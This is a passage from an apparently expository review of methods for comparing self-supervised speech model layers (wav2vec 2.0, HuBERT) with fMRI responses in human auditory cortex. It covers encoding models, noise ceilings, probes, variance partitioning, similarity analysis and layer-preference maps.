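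Finally, Vaidya and colleagues tested each fitted model by predicting the voxel's response to a ten-minute story not used in fitting (about 300 brain images) and correlating the prediction with the recording. This correlation is the prediction score, and its square is roughly the share of variation in the voxel's response that the prediction accounts for. A score of 0.30 therefore means about 9% of the variation.

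The test data must be separated in time from the training data. fMRI images taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is hearing, so holding out random single images would test the model on near-copies of its training data. Holding out a whole story or scanning run avoids this. *LITcoder* lists leakage between training and test data, along with head movement, among the factors that affect the scores.

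### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because part of every fMRI measurement is unrelated to the story. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes how to estimate this limit by playing the same stimulus several times. An encoding model makes the same prediction each time, so it can explain only the part of the response that repeats.

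Millet and colleagues instead estimated the limit from other listeners' responses. They predicted each of 290 listeners' responses from the average response of others who had heard the same stories, using the same kind of regression. The table compares this limit with the scores of wav2vec 2.0.

| Area | wav2vec 2.0 | Noise ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heschl's gyrus | 0.214 | 0.287 | 74% |
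| Superior temporal gyrus | 0.089 | 0.181 | 40% |
| Superior temporal sulcus | 0.063 | 0.196 | 31% |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 0.034 | 0.149 | 23% |
| All cortex | 0.025 | 0.117 | 19% |

An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, reached 67% of the ceiling in Heschl's gyrus. A high share of the ceiling therefore needn't reflect anything the model has learned.

A ceiling based on other listeners isn't a strict upper limit either. It misses responses that are reliable in one person but differ between people, which a model fitted to that person could in principle predict. It also includes everything listeners share, such as following the plot, which may partly explain why the gap is so wide outside auditory cortex.

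### Probes

A probe is the same regression, but it predicts a speech feature instead of a voxel's response. Vaidya and colleagues trained probes on the layers' responses to 80% of their 27 stories, keeping 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Ridge regression predicted the acoustic features, and linear classifiers predicted which phoneme or word the speaker was saying. Millet and colleagues ran their probes on 1,680 recordings of short sentences, and also predicted parts of speech and a measure of sentence meaning.

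A probe needs a baseline, since a classifier that always predicts the most common phoneme will be right some of the time. In the study by Vaidya and colleagues, probes on every layer beat that baseline. For HuBERT, they also shuffled the lists of numbers that stood for each word, so that "boat" might receive the list for "river". A probe that did equally well on the shuffled lists would only be memorising arbitrary pairings, but probes on every layer did considerably better on the real lists.

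A successful probe shows that a simple weighted sum can recover the feature from the layer, but not that the network uses the feature. If a probe fails, the layer may still contain the feature in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Vaidya and colleagues plotted normalised scores, which makes it easy to see where each feature peaks but hard to see by how much.

Probes and encoding models together don't establish which speech features a brain area responds to. Suppose a probe can decode phonemes from a layer, and that layer predicts the activity of a voxel in the superior temporal gyrus (STG). The voxel may still not respond to phonemes, because the layer also carries information about loudness, voice pitch and whether anyone is speaking, and any of these could explain the prediction.

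### Variance partitioning

Researchers try to close this gap by fitting three encoding models to the same voxel. One uses the layer (A), another uses a known set of speech features (B), and the last uses both. If $R^2$ is the share of variance that each model explains in held-out data, then

$$\text{unique}(A) = R^2(A,B) - R^2(B)$$
$$\text{shared} = R^2(A) + R^2(B) - R^2(A,B)$$

Suppose a HuBERT layer explains 0.10 of a voxel's variance, a set of articulatory features explains 0.08, and the two together explain 0.12. The layer's unique part is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, and the articulatory features' unique part is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. The shared part is 0.10 + 0.08 − 0.12 = 0.06. So articulatory features could account for 60% of what the layer explains, and the other 40% must come from something else in the layer.

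The shared part can't be attributed to either set, because a third property that correlates with both, such as how fast the speaker is talking, might be the real cause. The unique part shows only that the layer contains something useful that the chosen features lack, and a richer set of features might account for it.

The published numbers also can't be added up, because Vaidya and colleagues worked with squared correlations but reported the square roots of the parts. In the example above, the three parts would appear as 0.20, 0.14 and 0.24, which add up to 0.58, although the joint model's score is only about 0.35.

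The arithmetic can fail because it assumes that a model with more features never predicts worse. Lin, Naselaris and colleagues (2024) found in *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* that joining two feature sets often lowers the score on held-out data, because the regression must estimate more weights from the same amount of data. If the joint model in the example explained only 0.07, the layer's unique part would be −0.01 and the shared part would be 0.11, more than either set explains by itself.

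One remedy is banded ridge regression, which gives each feature set its own penalty, since a layer with hundreds of numbers and a list of 14 articulatory features rarely need the same one. Vaidya and colleagues used it, as did Shimizu and colleagues, who also set negative values of explained variance to zero. Lin and colleagues instead propose stacking, which fits a separate model to each feature set and then mixes the predictions, using weights that can't be negative and add up to one. In their tests on simulated data and on fMRI responses to pictures, the mixture usually predicted the data at least as well as the best single model.

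Comparing layers with one another is harder still. Thirteen layers can be combined in 8,191 ways, and neighbouring layers contain much the same information, so each layer may uniquely explain very little of a voxel's response even if all of them predict it well. Lin and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons by using the fact that each layer is computed from the one before. Vaidya and colleagues avoided the problem by partitioning variance only between a single HuBERT layer, either 1 or 9, and three sets of speech features.

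### Representational similarity analysis

The main alternative to regression is representational similarity analysis, which compares patterns of similarity. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* applies both methods to a wide range of audio networks, using fMRI responses to 165 everyday sounds. For the similarity analysis, the researchers measured how different the response patterns across voxels were for each pair of sounds, which gave a table of 13,530 distances. They then built a matching table from a model layer and correlated the two. A layer scores well if sounds that evoke similar patterns in the brain also evoke similar patterns in the layer.

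Representational similarity analysis has no weights to fit, so every number in a layer contributes to the distances it compares. A layer that contains a good copy of the brain's representation can therefore score badly if it also contains a lot of irrelevant material. Regression can give that material little weight and predict a voxel from the few numbers that track it. Representational similarity analysis also needs a pattern across many voxels, so it assigns a best layer to a region rather than to a single voxel. The two methods agree only loosely on which layer is best.

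Whichever method they use, researchers who pick the best-scoring of many layers and report its score on the same data will overstate the match, because they picked it partly for noise that happened to raise its score. The comparison of audio networks avoids this by choosing the best layer on one half of the sounds and scoring it on the other.

### Two meanings of "preference"

A statement such as "auditory cortex prefers early layers" can mean either that early layers predict it best (absolute preference) or that they predict it better than expected, given how well they predict the rest of the brain (relative preference). A brain area's absolute and relative preferences can be for different layers.

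Take an invented network with three layers and two voxels, one in auditory cortex and one in the angular gyrus.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory voxel, score | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Angular gyrus voxel, score | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Auditory voxel, centred | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Angular gyrus voxel, centred | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Both voxels have their highest absolute score in the middle layer. Centring removes each voxel's average over the layers and each layer's average over the voxels. For the auditory voxel in the early layer, the centred score is 0.30 minus the voxel's mean of 0.32 and the layer's mean of 0.175, plus the overall mean of 0.215, which gives +0.02. After centring, the auditory voxel seems to match the early layer best and the angular gyrus voxel the later ones.

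Vaidya and colleagues centred their scores in this way before mapping layer preference. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main pattern of variation in a table of numbers. The main pattern was a contrast between the lower and upper-middle layers of HuBERT, and it accounted for 57% of the variation left after centring. Their map of early and late preferences therefore shows relative preference. This matters because layer 9 predicted best on average, both across the cortex and within auditory cortex.

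Relative preference is a valid measure. If the early layer scores worse everywhere but by a smaller margin in auditory cortex, then auditory cortex probably shares more with it than other areas do. But the centred values in each column must sum to zero, so unless all the voxels have the same profile, some will appear to prefer early layers whatever the raw scores are.

Centring can also make a difference in noise look like a difference in layer preference. Suppose one voxel scores 0.20, 0.40 and 0.36 across three layers, and a noisier one scores exactly half as much in each, so their profiles have the same shape. After centring, the noisier voxel's scores are +0.03, −0.02 and −0.01, as if it preferred the early layer. Dividing each voxel's scores by its noise ceiling before centring would remove the effect. This bias probably doesn't explain the reported gradient, because it makes the best-predicted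 voxels appear to prefer the layers that score highest overall. Where auditory cortex has the highest scores, as it did for Millet and colleagues, the bias works against finding an early preference there.

### Flat curves and circular averages

Absolute preference can also mislead, because neighbouring layers often score almost the same. The auditory voxel above scores 0.34 in the middle layer and 0.32 in the late one. With 300 test images, a correlation of this size varies by about 0.05 by chance, and by more if the images resemble their neighbours. Layers tested on the same images share much of that error, so a gap of 0.02 could still be real, but in a single voxel it may well not be. A map that colours each voxel by its best layer does not show how far that layer outscored the others.

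Averaging over people helps, but averaging their best layers can make noisy voxels appear to match the middle of the network. If noise alone determined a voxel's best layer, each of the 19 layers that Millet and colleagues compared would be chosen equally often, and the average would be layer 10. To guard against this, Millet and colleagues placed the layers on a circle with 20 positions and averaged the listeners' best layers around it, as one might average times of day.

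The circular average places the layers on a circle, where the first and last are only two steps apart, although they are the two most distant layers in the network. If the best layer were the first for half the listeners and the 17th for the other half, an ordinary average would give the ninth. The circular average gives the 19th, the last layer, which was no listener's best. This does no harm when listeners broadly agree, but when they don't, the method can average a mixture of early and late layers to one at the extreme. That is a drawback in a study of whether brain areas match early or late layers.

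### What a high score can establish

Regression uses any information in a layer that helps predict a voxel, provided that a weighted sum can extract it. A deep layer that still carries some acoustic detail can predict an acoustic voxel through that detail, whatever else the layer represents. Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore conclude only that if an encoding model predicts a voxel, some of the information in its features is also present in the voxel's activity. Successful prediction doesn't show whether the brain and the network arrived at that information by similar steps.

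Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the limits of the methods by replacing the brain with networks whose design they knew. They used six vision networks, so the results apply to speech only by analogy. Each network in turn stood in for the brain, and they checked whether a network of the same design, usually trained from a different random start, predicted it best.

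Regression usually scored the right design highest, but for several layers in three of the networks it scored another design higher. Someone relying on these scores would have concluded that ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, was a recurrent network. A method related to representational similarity analysis always ranked the right design first, though other designs sometimes scored nearly as high. These tests had no measurement noise and no blood response to blur the timing, so identifying the right design from real brain data should be harder.

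### A test with text models

The most direct recent challenge to the idea that layer depth corresponds to cortical depth comes from work on text models. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used fMRI recordings of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They gave the transcript to multilingual BERT, which has 12 transformer layers, and fitted encoding models to 400 regions of cortex and 16 deeper structures. They measured each region's absolute preference, meaning the layer with the highest average score.

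The maps showed no reproducible progression from early layers in sensory areas to late layers in association areas. Early layers did best in the posterior STG for Mandarin, in frontal regions for English and in the occipital lobe, which mainly handles vision, for French. In most regions, most pairs of layers didn't differ significantly in performance, even though their representations grew steadily less alike the further apart the layers were. GPT-2, which processes text only from left to right, gave a similar result on the English data. Mistral, a larger model, showed clearer differences between layers, but only in limited areas and without a simple progression.

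Yang and colleagues also resampled their participants 5,000 times to test whether the preferred layers were stable. In each language, the layer chosen most often matched the original choice in about nine out of ten regions. Resampling the same people tends to return the same layer even when its margin over the others is small, so this agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it appears. The stability of a region's preference in one language was almost uncorrelated with its stability in another (correlations between 0.001 and 0.022).

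The study used text models, so it doesn't test whether speech models line up with the cortex. A text model receives words that are already identified. It has no acoustic or phonetic stage and can't show the step from sound to word, which is the main concern of the claim about speech models. Yang and colleagues also averaged over all the voxels in a region, which could hide local differences, and they used a single story with simple grammar. They acknowledge that studies define "hierarchy" in several ways and that a different definition or recording method might give a different answer. A relative measure like the one Vaidya and colleagues used might have shown a gradient that a map of best layers missed.

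The text model's highest scores were in primary auditory cortex, although it had received no sound. The likely reason is that the researchers had to align each word's features with the moment the listener heard it, so the features also indicated when someone was speaking and how fast. A regression can use this timing information to predict activity in auditory cortex, and a deep layer of a speech model carries the same information.

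## What each layer of a speech model encodes

Vaidya and colleagues ran their probes on four self-supervised models: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, the small recurrent model APC and the original wav2vec, which has only convolutional layers. In most of them, the lowest layers best predicted how much energy the sound had in each frequency band, and slightly higher layers best predicted spectrotemporal features. The upper-middle layers were best for identifying words. In wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the uppermost layers were best for identifying phonemes, although phonemes should have come before words, since words consist of them.

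Other researchers have found the same shift from acoustic detail to speech sounds using quite different methods. The order in which layers encode phonemes, words and meanings is less consistent, and depends on the model's training and on how researchers measured its layers.

### From acoustic detail to speech sounds

Li and colleagues used regression to predict the activity of each HuBERT unit (a unit supplies one of the 768 numbers in a transformer layer) from known features of the speech, the reverse of what a probe does. They then used variance partitioning to find what each set of features explained on its own.

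At the output of the convolutional layers, spectrogram features uniquely explained 20.0% of the variance and phonetic features 1.70%. By the fourth transformer layer, phonetic features explained more than spectrogram features (3.45% against 2.66%). The phonetic share peaked at layer 11, at 3.98%, where the spectrogram share was 2.85%. Most of the change therefore comes from the loss of acoustic detail by layer 4.

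The unique share of 4% is an average over all the units, so it can be small even in a layer that supposedly specialises in phonemes, whereas a probe can rely on the few units that carry the phoneme. Li and colleagues also used static phonetic features, which described a /t/ the same way in every word, so neither share includes anything in the layer that depends on the surrounding speech.

In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) avoided trained classifiers and used canonical correlation analysis. The method takes a layer's activations $X$ and a set of speech features $Y$ for the same moments, and finds the weighted sum of each that correlate most strongly with one another:

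$$(v_1, w_1) = \arg\max_{v,w} \; \mathrm{corr}(v^\top X,\; w^\top Y)$$

It then finds further pairs of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A weighted average of all these correlations gives a score with a maximum of 1. In the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, the score for spectrogram features was above 0.75 from the fourth convolutional layer to the second transformer layer. The network receives only the raw waveform, so it had learned to compute something close to the spectrogram that engineers used to supply as input.

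Some properties of speech don't follow this order. Li and colleagues found that pitch and the loudness envelope were spread fairly evenly over HuBERT's layers. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026), Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues measured absolute and relative pitch separately and found that they varied differently across layers. Absolute pitch, in cycles per second, was easiest to recover from the first transformer layer at every stage of training. By the end of training, probes on that layer explained 89% of the variation in absolute pitch in HuBERT and 92% in wav2vec 2.0, while probes on HuBERT's eighth layer explained only about 69%. Relative pitch, meaning whether the voice is high or low for that speaker, was almost equally recoverable from every layer, with a slight peak in the middle layers.

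The boundaries between phonemes were also about equally detectable in all 12 layers. Much of this detectability must come from the sound itself or from the architecture, because a network trained for only 100 updates detected boundaries nearly as well as a fully trained one. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.65 and 0.68, compared with 0.76 for the fully trained HuBERT and 0.79 for wav2vec 2.0. Training mattered much more for phoneme identity, where the best layer scored about 0.18 after 100 updates, compared with 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0 after full training.

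### How linguistic content rises and falls

In wav2vec 2.0, the middle layers encode more linguistic information than the layers closest to the output. When Pasad and colleagues compared each transformer layer with the convolutional output, the similarity fell towards the middle of the network and then rose again, as if the later layers were reconstructing the input. In the 12-layer version, phonetic content peaked around layers 6 and 7, and word identity followed nearly the same curve. Similarity to GloVe vectors, which represent a word's meaning using the words that occur near it in text, peaked at layers 7 and 8.

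The return towards the input makes sense because wav2vec 2.0's training targets come from the convolutional output. The middle layers can encode whatever helps predict those targets.

Measured information about a phoneme can increase with depth, even though each layer receives only the output of the layer below, because the scores cover only the frames inside the phoneme or word. Attention can raise a score by bringing in information from elsewhere in the recording, or lower it by spreading information to other frames. A score that falls with depth therefore doesn't prove that the network has discarded anything.

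The 24-layer version came closer to the classical account, in which words replace phonetic detail. When it was trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, its phonetic content peaked at layer 11, dipped, and peaked again at layers 18 and 19. Word identity was strongest from layer 12 to layer 18, roughly where phonetic content dipped. A network of the same size trained on only 960 hours had no dip, so Pasad and colleagues attribute the dip to the amount of training data.

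The last two layers often broke the trend of the layers before them. This irregularity disappeared when the researchers masked parts of the input, as in training, and analyzed only the masked stretches. The last two layers then also encoded more phonetic and word information, while the other layers encoded less. Normally, without masking, the last two layers work outside the conditions they were trained for.

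*Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) examines whether other models follow the same path. It covers 11 of them, including some trained on images or video as well as speech. In models of the wav2vec 2.0 type, including one trained on 53 languages, phonetic and word content peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the top. In HuBERT and WavLM, it peaked in higher layers. Representations hardly changed from layer to layer in an untrained network, so the architecture alone doesn't produce these patterns.

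Pasad and colleagues suspected that HuBERT's peaks at higher layers depended more on its training targets than on the form of its loss. Hsu and colleagues had already reported that HuBERT's phonetic content peaks at a lower layer after the first round of training, when the targets are still acoustic.

### Why phonemes appear to come after words

The gap between the phoneme peak and the word peak is small. Huo and Dunbar (2026) trained linear probes on the published 12-layer models to identify the phoneme in each 20-millisecond frame of English audiobooks. The table gives the percentage of frames that the probes got right.

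| Layer | Conv. output | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 85 | 86 | 86 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 51 | 72 | 78 | 83 | 84 | 84 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 74 |

In the same study, the probes identified words best from layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0, with an accuracy of a little over 90%. Phonemes therefore peak at or after words in both models, but the lead is only about one percentage point. The curves that Vaidya and colleagues plotted are normalised, so they don't show how small such a lead is. In their figure caption, they place phonemes and words together in the upper-middle layers.

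Tanibata and colleagues trained both models from scratch and found that phoneme information peaked below the top layer in each. In HuBERT it peaked at layer 9 and declined slightly over the last two layers. In wav2vec 2.0 it peaked at layer 8, and the score fell from 0.83 at that layer to 0.69 at layer 12. The larger and more consistent effect is that HuBERT keeps phoneme information to the end, while wav2vec 2.0 loses much of it in the last two layers.

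Vaidya and colleagues suggest that the encoding of phonemes in late layers may reflect the influence of word context. People use their knowledge of words to work out unclear speech sounds, and a network might similarly recognise a word in its middle layers and then use it to refine the phonemes. If this were a sufficient explanation, wav2vec 2.0 should also encode phonemes well in its late layers, because its middle layers identify words very well too. Instead, its phoneme scores fall soon after its word scores peak.

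The training targets offer a simpler explanation, and several researchers have tested it by changing one thing at a time. HuBERT starts its second round of training from new random weights, with targets from a middle layer of the first-round network. That layer has already abstracted away from the acoustics. If those targets resemble speech sounds, the top of the second network has to produce something similar.

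Tanibata and colleagues compared the two rounds after 250,000 training updates each. The architecture and loss were the same, and only the targets differed. The best layer for phonemes moved from 5 to 9. The exact layer numbers mean little, because each model was trained only once and layer 5 scored less than 0.002 above the next-best layer in the first round. The broader change is more convincing. The average score in layers 10 to 12 rose from 0.61 at the end of the first round to 0.74 at the end of the second, while the average in layers 1 to 3 barely moved.

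Huo and Dunbar tested the effect of the loss in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025). They built a version of HuBERT that used wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss, and trained it and the ordinary version for two rounds each. The loss made less difference than the second round of training. With either loss, word content in the first-round network peaked at layers 6 and 7 and phoneme content dropped sharply after layer 9, while in the second-round network word content peaked at layer 9 and both kinds of content stayed high towards the top.

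Longer training didn't have the same effect. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 500,000 updates, as many as the two rounds of HuBERT training together, still resembled a first-round HuBERT model. A third round of HuBERT training again increased the information about words in the final layers but left the information about phonemes about the same. Information about who was speaking declined in those layers with each round.

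The evidence also extends beyond English. De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch and examined nine levels of structure. They mostly measured how well a layer grouped examples of the same phoneme, syllable or word, rather than training classifiers for every level. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, acoustic, phonetic and syllable structure peaked in that order, followed by most measures of words and grammar, which peaked together at layer 7.

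Second-round HuBERT reversed part of this order. Meaning and grammar peaked in lower layers than phonemes, syllables and word forms (how words sound). Phonemes and word forms both moved to higher layers. This reversal is broader than the one Vaidya and colleagues reported, and it appeared only in the models with refined targets.

These experiments explain why the top of HuBERT holds phonemes, but the network could still use the identity of the word to work out masked sounds. De Heer Kloots and colleagues leave open whether the phoneme information in the last layers benefits from the more abstract information in the layers below. Researchers could test this by removing word information from the middle layers and checking whether phonemes become harder to identify at the top. Until someone does, the late phoneme peak is weak evidence that the model perceives speech as people do, because the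 choice of training targets alone can produce it.

### Whether the models encode words or only their sounds

A probe that identifies "boat" might only be detecting /b/, the vowel and /t/. If so, the peak in word identification would be a by-product of good phonetic information, and the models would have no separate lexical level.

In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar tried to separate the two by subtracting the phonemes. They fitted a regression that predicted a frame's 768 numbers from its phoneme label alone, which gives roughly the average frame for each phoneme. They subtracted that prediction from the real frame,

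$$r_t = x_t - \hat{x}(p_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the frame, $p_t$ is its phoneme and $r_t$ is what remains. They then trained a word probe on the remainders. They repeated this with pairs of neighbouring phonemes and with triphones, which consist of a phoneme and its neighbours on both sides.

Subtracting single phonemes reduced the phoneme probe's accuracy from around 85% to below 30% in most middle layers, but hardly changed the pattern for words. Subtracting triphones reduced word accuracy much more in most layers, though the drop was smaller at layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Even in those layers, accuracy fell substantially for words of three to six phonemes, but it stayed well above the 50.3% that guessing the most common word for each triphone would achieve.

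Each frame in these layers therefore carries information about the whole word, not just the sounds next to it. Neither the masking nor the targets guaranteed this. A masked stretch of 200 milliseconds contains only about three phonemes, so a network could have learned only short sequences of sounds.

The subtraction didn't remove all the phoneme information. A phoneme probe was still right 27 to 29% of the time, compared with 11.6% for always guessing the most common phoneme. Huo and Dunbar point out that this remaining accuracy was about equal across the middle layers, while word accuracy varied a lot, so the two probes probably relied on different information. However, the longest sequence they removed was three phonemes, so a layer that encoded five or six phonemes in a row would also pass the test without representing the word as a unit.

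### How much meaning the layers hold

Huo and Dunbar's test concerns which word someone said, not what it means. Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) compared sound and meaning directly in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*. They collected pairs of words that sound alike, such as "mind" and "mound", and pairs of synonyms. For each pair, they measured the cosine similarity between the two words' representations and subtracted the average for random pairs.

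Choi and colleagues compared how six speech models, including versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, represent pairs of words. In every layer of every model, synonyms were more alike than random pairs, but words that sound alike were much closer still. The same layers captured both kinds of similarity best, so the models had no separate, later stage for meaning. Translations between English and six other languages were also closer than random pairs, even in a WavLM model trained only on English, but similar-sounding words were again far closer.

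Huo and Dunbar object that with cosine similarity, as with representational similarity analysis, irrelevant material can obscure a small part of the representation that encodes meaning very well. A regression could still find that part, even though sound dominates the distances between words. Choi and colleagues also cut each word out of its sentence before the network processed it, so the network had no context to use.

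High scores on tasks that involve meaning can overstate how much meaning a speech model encodes. Speech models exceed 99% accuracy on Fluent Speech Commands, which tests whether a computer can work out what a speaker wants, such as to change the language. But Choi and colleagues got 100% on its standard version with a simple classifier that received only how many times each word appeared in a command, so knowing which words someone said is enough to pass.

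Better evidence for meaning comes from whole sentences. In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (2023), Pasad, Chien and colleagues averaged each layer's output over a spoken sentence, then compared how similar pairs of sentences were in the model with how similar people rated their meanings. Counting shared words gives a correlation of 0.4 with the human ratings. The best layers of the speech models scored at least 50% higher. The highest speech-model score was 0.64, from a version of HuBERT trained further on images and spoken captions, while a text model reached 0.77. The speech models therefore seem to capture something beyond which words a sentence contains, though less than a text model does.

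This study also compared the layers at which information about pronunciation, grammar and meaning peaks in ten models. In the 12-layer versions, grammar and meaning peaked in the same few layers. BERT, a text model, spreads different kinds of linguistic information over different layers. Pasad and colleagues suggest that speech models have less room for this because they use most of their layers to identify the sounds, whereas a text model starts with words or pieces of words.

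Pasad and colleagues found that pronunciation peaked in lower layers than grammar and meaning in all ten models, including HuBERT. This is the expected order, but it contradicts what de Heer Kloots and colleagues found in their second-round Dutch models. The two studies differed in language and method. Pasad and colleagues correlated the layers with vectors designed to capture pronunciation and with broad categories of meaning, such as whether a noun refers to a group. De Heer Kloots and colleagues measured how well word forms clustered, and compared distances between words with those in a text model. They warn that their measures of meaning might partly reflect how words sound. No study has applied both methods to the same network, so the order of word form and meaning in HuBERT remains unsettled.

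## Which cortical areas prefer early or late layers in fMRI

The best-known early map of network layers onto human auditory cortex came from a supervised network. *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses* (Kell, Yamins and colleagues, 2018) trained a convolutional network to identify which of 587 words was spoken in the middle of a two-second clip and which of 41 genres a piece of music belonged to, with background noise added in both tasks. The input was a cochleagram, a kind of spectrogram that imitates the output of the cochlea. The two tasks shared the first seven layers, and then the network split into speech and music branches of five layers each.

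Kell and colleagues scanned eight people as they listened to 165 everyday two-second sounds, only 52 of which were speech or music. They summarised each voxel's response to a sound as a single number, averaged each layer's activity over the length of the sound, and fitted a regression on half of the sounds to predict responses to the other half. Intermediate layers predicted responses best in primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers did best in the areas in front of it, to its side and behind it. To measure the size of the difference, they also subtracted the variance explained by the third convolutional layer from that explained by the fifth. This gave a similar map, both on average and in individual listeners.

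Primary auditory cortex therefore matched the middle of this network rather than its beginning. The first and last layers predicted auditory cortex poorly, so Kell and colleagues left them out of the comparison. Across all of auditory cortex, the network explained a median of 69.9% of the variance after correction for noise, compared with 55.1% for a standard set of spectrotemporal filters.

An earlier paper, *Brains on Beats* (Güçlü, Thielen and colleagues, 2016), found a gradient of this kind with a network trained to tag music. It used representational similarity analysis to compare the network with the responses of 12 listeners to 25 music clips. Shallow layers were mostly the best match around Heschl's gyrus, and deep layers were the best match towards the angular gyrus. But the match weakened in that direction, so deep layers did best in the areas that resembled the network least. Over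 the whole superior temporal gyrus (STG), the first layer had the highest correlation with the brain (0.68) and the eighth and last layer had the lowest (0.44). *Brains on Beats* also cites an earlier result from a network trained on speech.

### The step out of primary auditory cortex

A single network could produce such a map by chance. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, checked this with 19 trained networks. Nine were public models for tasks such as speech recognition, captioning and separating voices. They made the other ten by training each of two architectures on four tasks separately and on three of those tasks together. They used the recordings from Kell's eight listeners and from 20 other people who heard the same 165 sounds.

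Tuckute and colleagues compared regions using the 15 networks that predicted auditory cortex better than the spectrotemporal filters did. They placed each network's layers on a scale from 0 (the first) to 1 (the last) and found the typical best layer for primary auditory cortex and for three non-primary areas in front of, beside and behind it. In nearly every network, the best layer for each non-primary area was deeper than the best layer for primary cortex. The difference was statistically significant in all six comparisons (three areas in two groups of listeners) and disappeared when they shuffled the networks' weights.

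The three non-primary areas did not differ reliably from one another in either group of listeners, which does not support a longer hierarchy in the layers. The test compared only 15 networks, so it could have missed a small difference, and the areas came from an anatomical atlas, whose boundaries may not match those of a finer hierarchy. Still, the same test detected the difference between primary and non-primary cortex every time.

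Non-primary cortex matches deeper layers than primary cortex, but the exact depths are much less certain. Tuckute and colleagues found the best layer for each of four areas in 15 networks, using both regression and representational similarity analysis. Both methods placed non-primary cortex deeper, but the best layers they gave were only weakly related across the 60 pairs of values (R² = 0.21). Measurement noise can't be the main reason, because each method gave similar best layers for the two groups of listeners (R² = 0.87 for regression and 0.94 for representational similarity analysis). A statement such as "this area matches layer 7" therefore holds only for the method that produced it.

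The results describe which sounds each area responds to, not how the areas connect, and the researchers say that the regional differences need not reflect strictly sequential processing.

### The same step without speech

Phonemes and words can't explain why primary and non-primary cortex prefer different layers. When Kell and colleagues removed all the speech and music from their set of sounds and repeated the analysis on the remaining 113, earlier layers still predicted primary cortex best, and later layers still predicted non-primary cortex best.

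Something more general must change between these layers, and Kell and colleagues suggest one possible change. Classifiers could identify words in quiet recordings fairly well from intermediate layers, but they needed deeper layers when there was background noise. The deeper layers also responded more strongly to sounds whose statistics change over time than to steady, noise-like sounds. Non-primary cortex showed the same difference, whereas primary cortex responded about equally to both kinds. This comparison also excluded speech and music. Deeper layers and non-primary cortex may therefore share a weaker response to steady background noise, which helps a listener follow speech but is not a phonetic or lexical level of processing.

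The same caution applies to speech models. If HuBERT's deeper layers predict the STG better than its early layers do, the reason needn't be that the deeper layers and the STG both represent phonemes.

### Maps of the whole cortex during stories

Experiments with two-second sounds provide little evidence about the cortical areas involved in following a story. Evidence about these areas comes from people listening to continuous speech. For example, Vaidya and colleagues compared six such listeners' responses with every layer of four self-supervised models.

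HuBERT's layer 9 had the highest average score of any layer in these models, both across the whole cortex and within auditory cortex. It scored higher than the word features within auditory cortex and almost as high across the whole cortex. The lower layers did about as well as the upper-middle ones only in primary auditory cortex.

The regional map shows the main contrast in HuBERT's centred scores, which is between its lower and upper-middle layers. This contrast explained 57% of the variation, and no other component explained as much as 10%. Primary auditory cortex was on the lower-layer side, while the angular gyrus and precuneus were on the upper-middle-layer side.

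This preference is relative, because the lower layers still predict primary auditory cortex worse than the upper-middle layers do, but by a smaller margin than in other areas. The published map covers only one of the six listeners, and only the voxels that HuBERT predicted well (an average score above 0.15 across its layers).

Vaidya and colleagues checked the map of layer preferences against features whose content is known. Within auditory cortex, voxels that the spectrotemporal features predicted better tended to prefer the lower layers (prediction score correlated at −0.33 with preference for the upper-middle layers). Across the whole cortex, voxels that the word features predicted better tended to prefer the upper-middle layers (a correlation of 0.449).

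Some of the positive correlation with the word features could come from reliability alone, because centring biases reliable voxels towards the layers that score highest overall, here the upper-middle ones, and reliable voxels also tend to get higher scores from any useful set of features. This bias would push the correlation with the spectrotemporal features to be positive too, so the negative correlation found there is better evidence that the map reflects a real difference between voxels.

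Millet and colleagues measured absolute preference, in far more people. They trained wav2vec 2.0 from scratch on about 600 hours of speech in each of three languages and compared each version with the fMRI responses of listeners who spoke that language. Of the 412 listeners, 351 heard English, 33 Mandarin and 28 French, so the combined map mostly reflects English speakers.

The convolutional layers predicted fMRI responses less well than the transformer layers. Among the transformer layers, the first ones were best for most voxels in Heschl's gyrus, and deeper ones were best in the superior temporal sulcus and the inferior frontal gyrus. Millet and colleagues report that this progression extends into the motor areas of both hemispheres. They also point out that it fits known anatomy, since the superior temporal sulcus and the front of the temporal lobe both send fibres to the inferior frontal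 gyrus.

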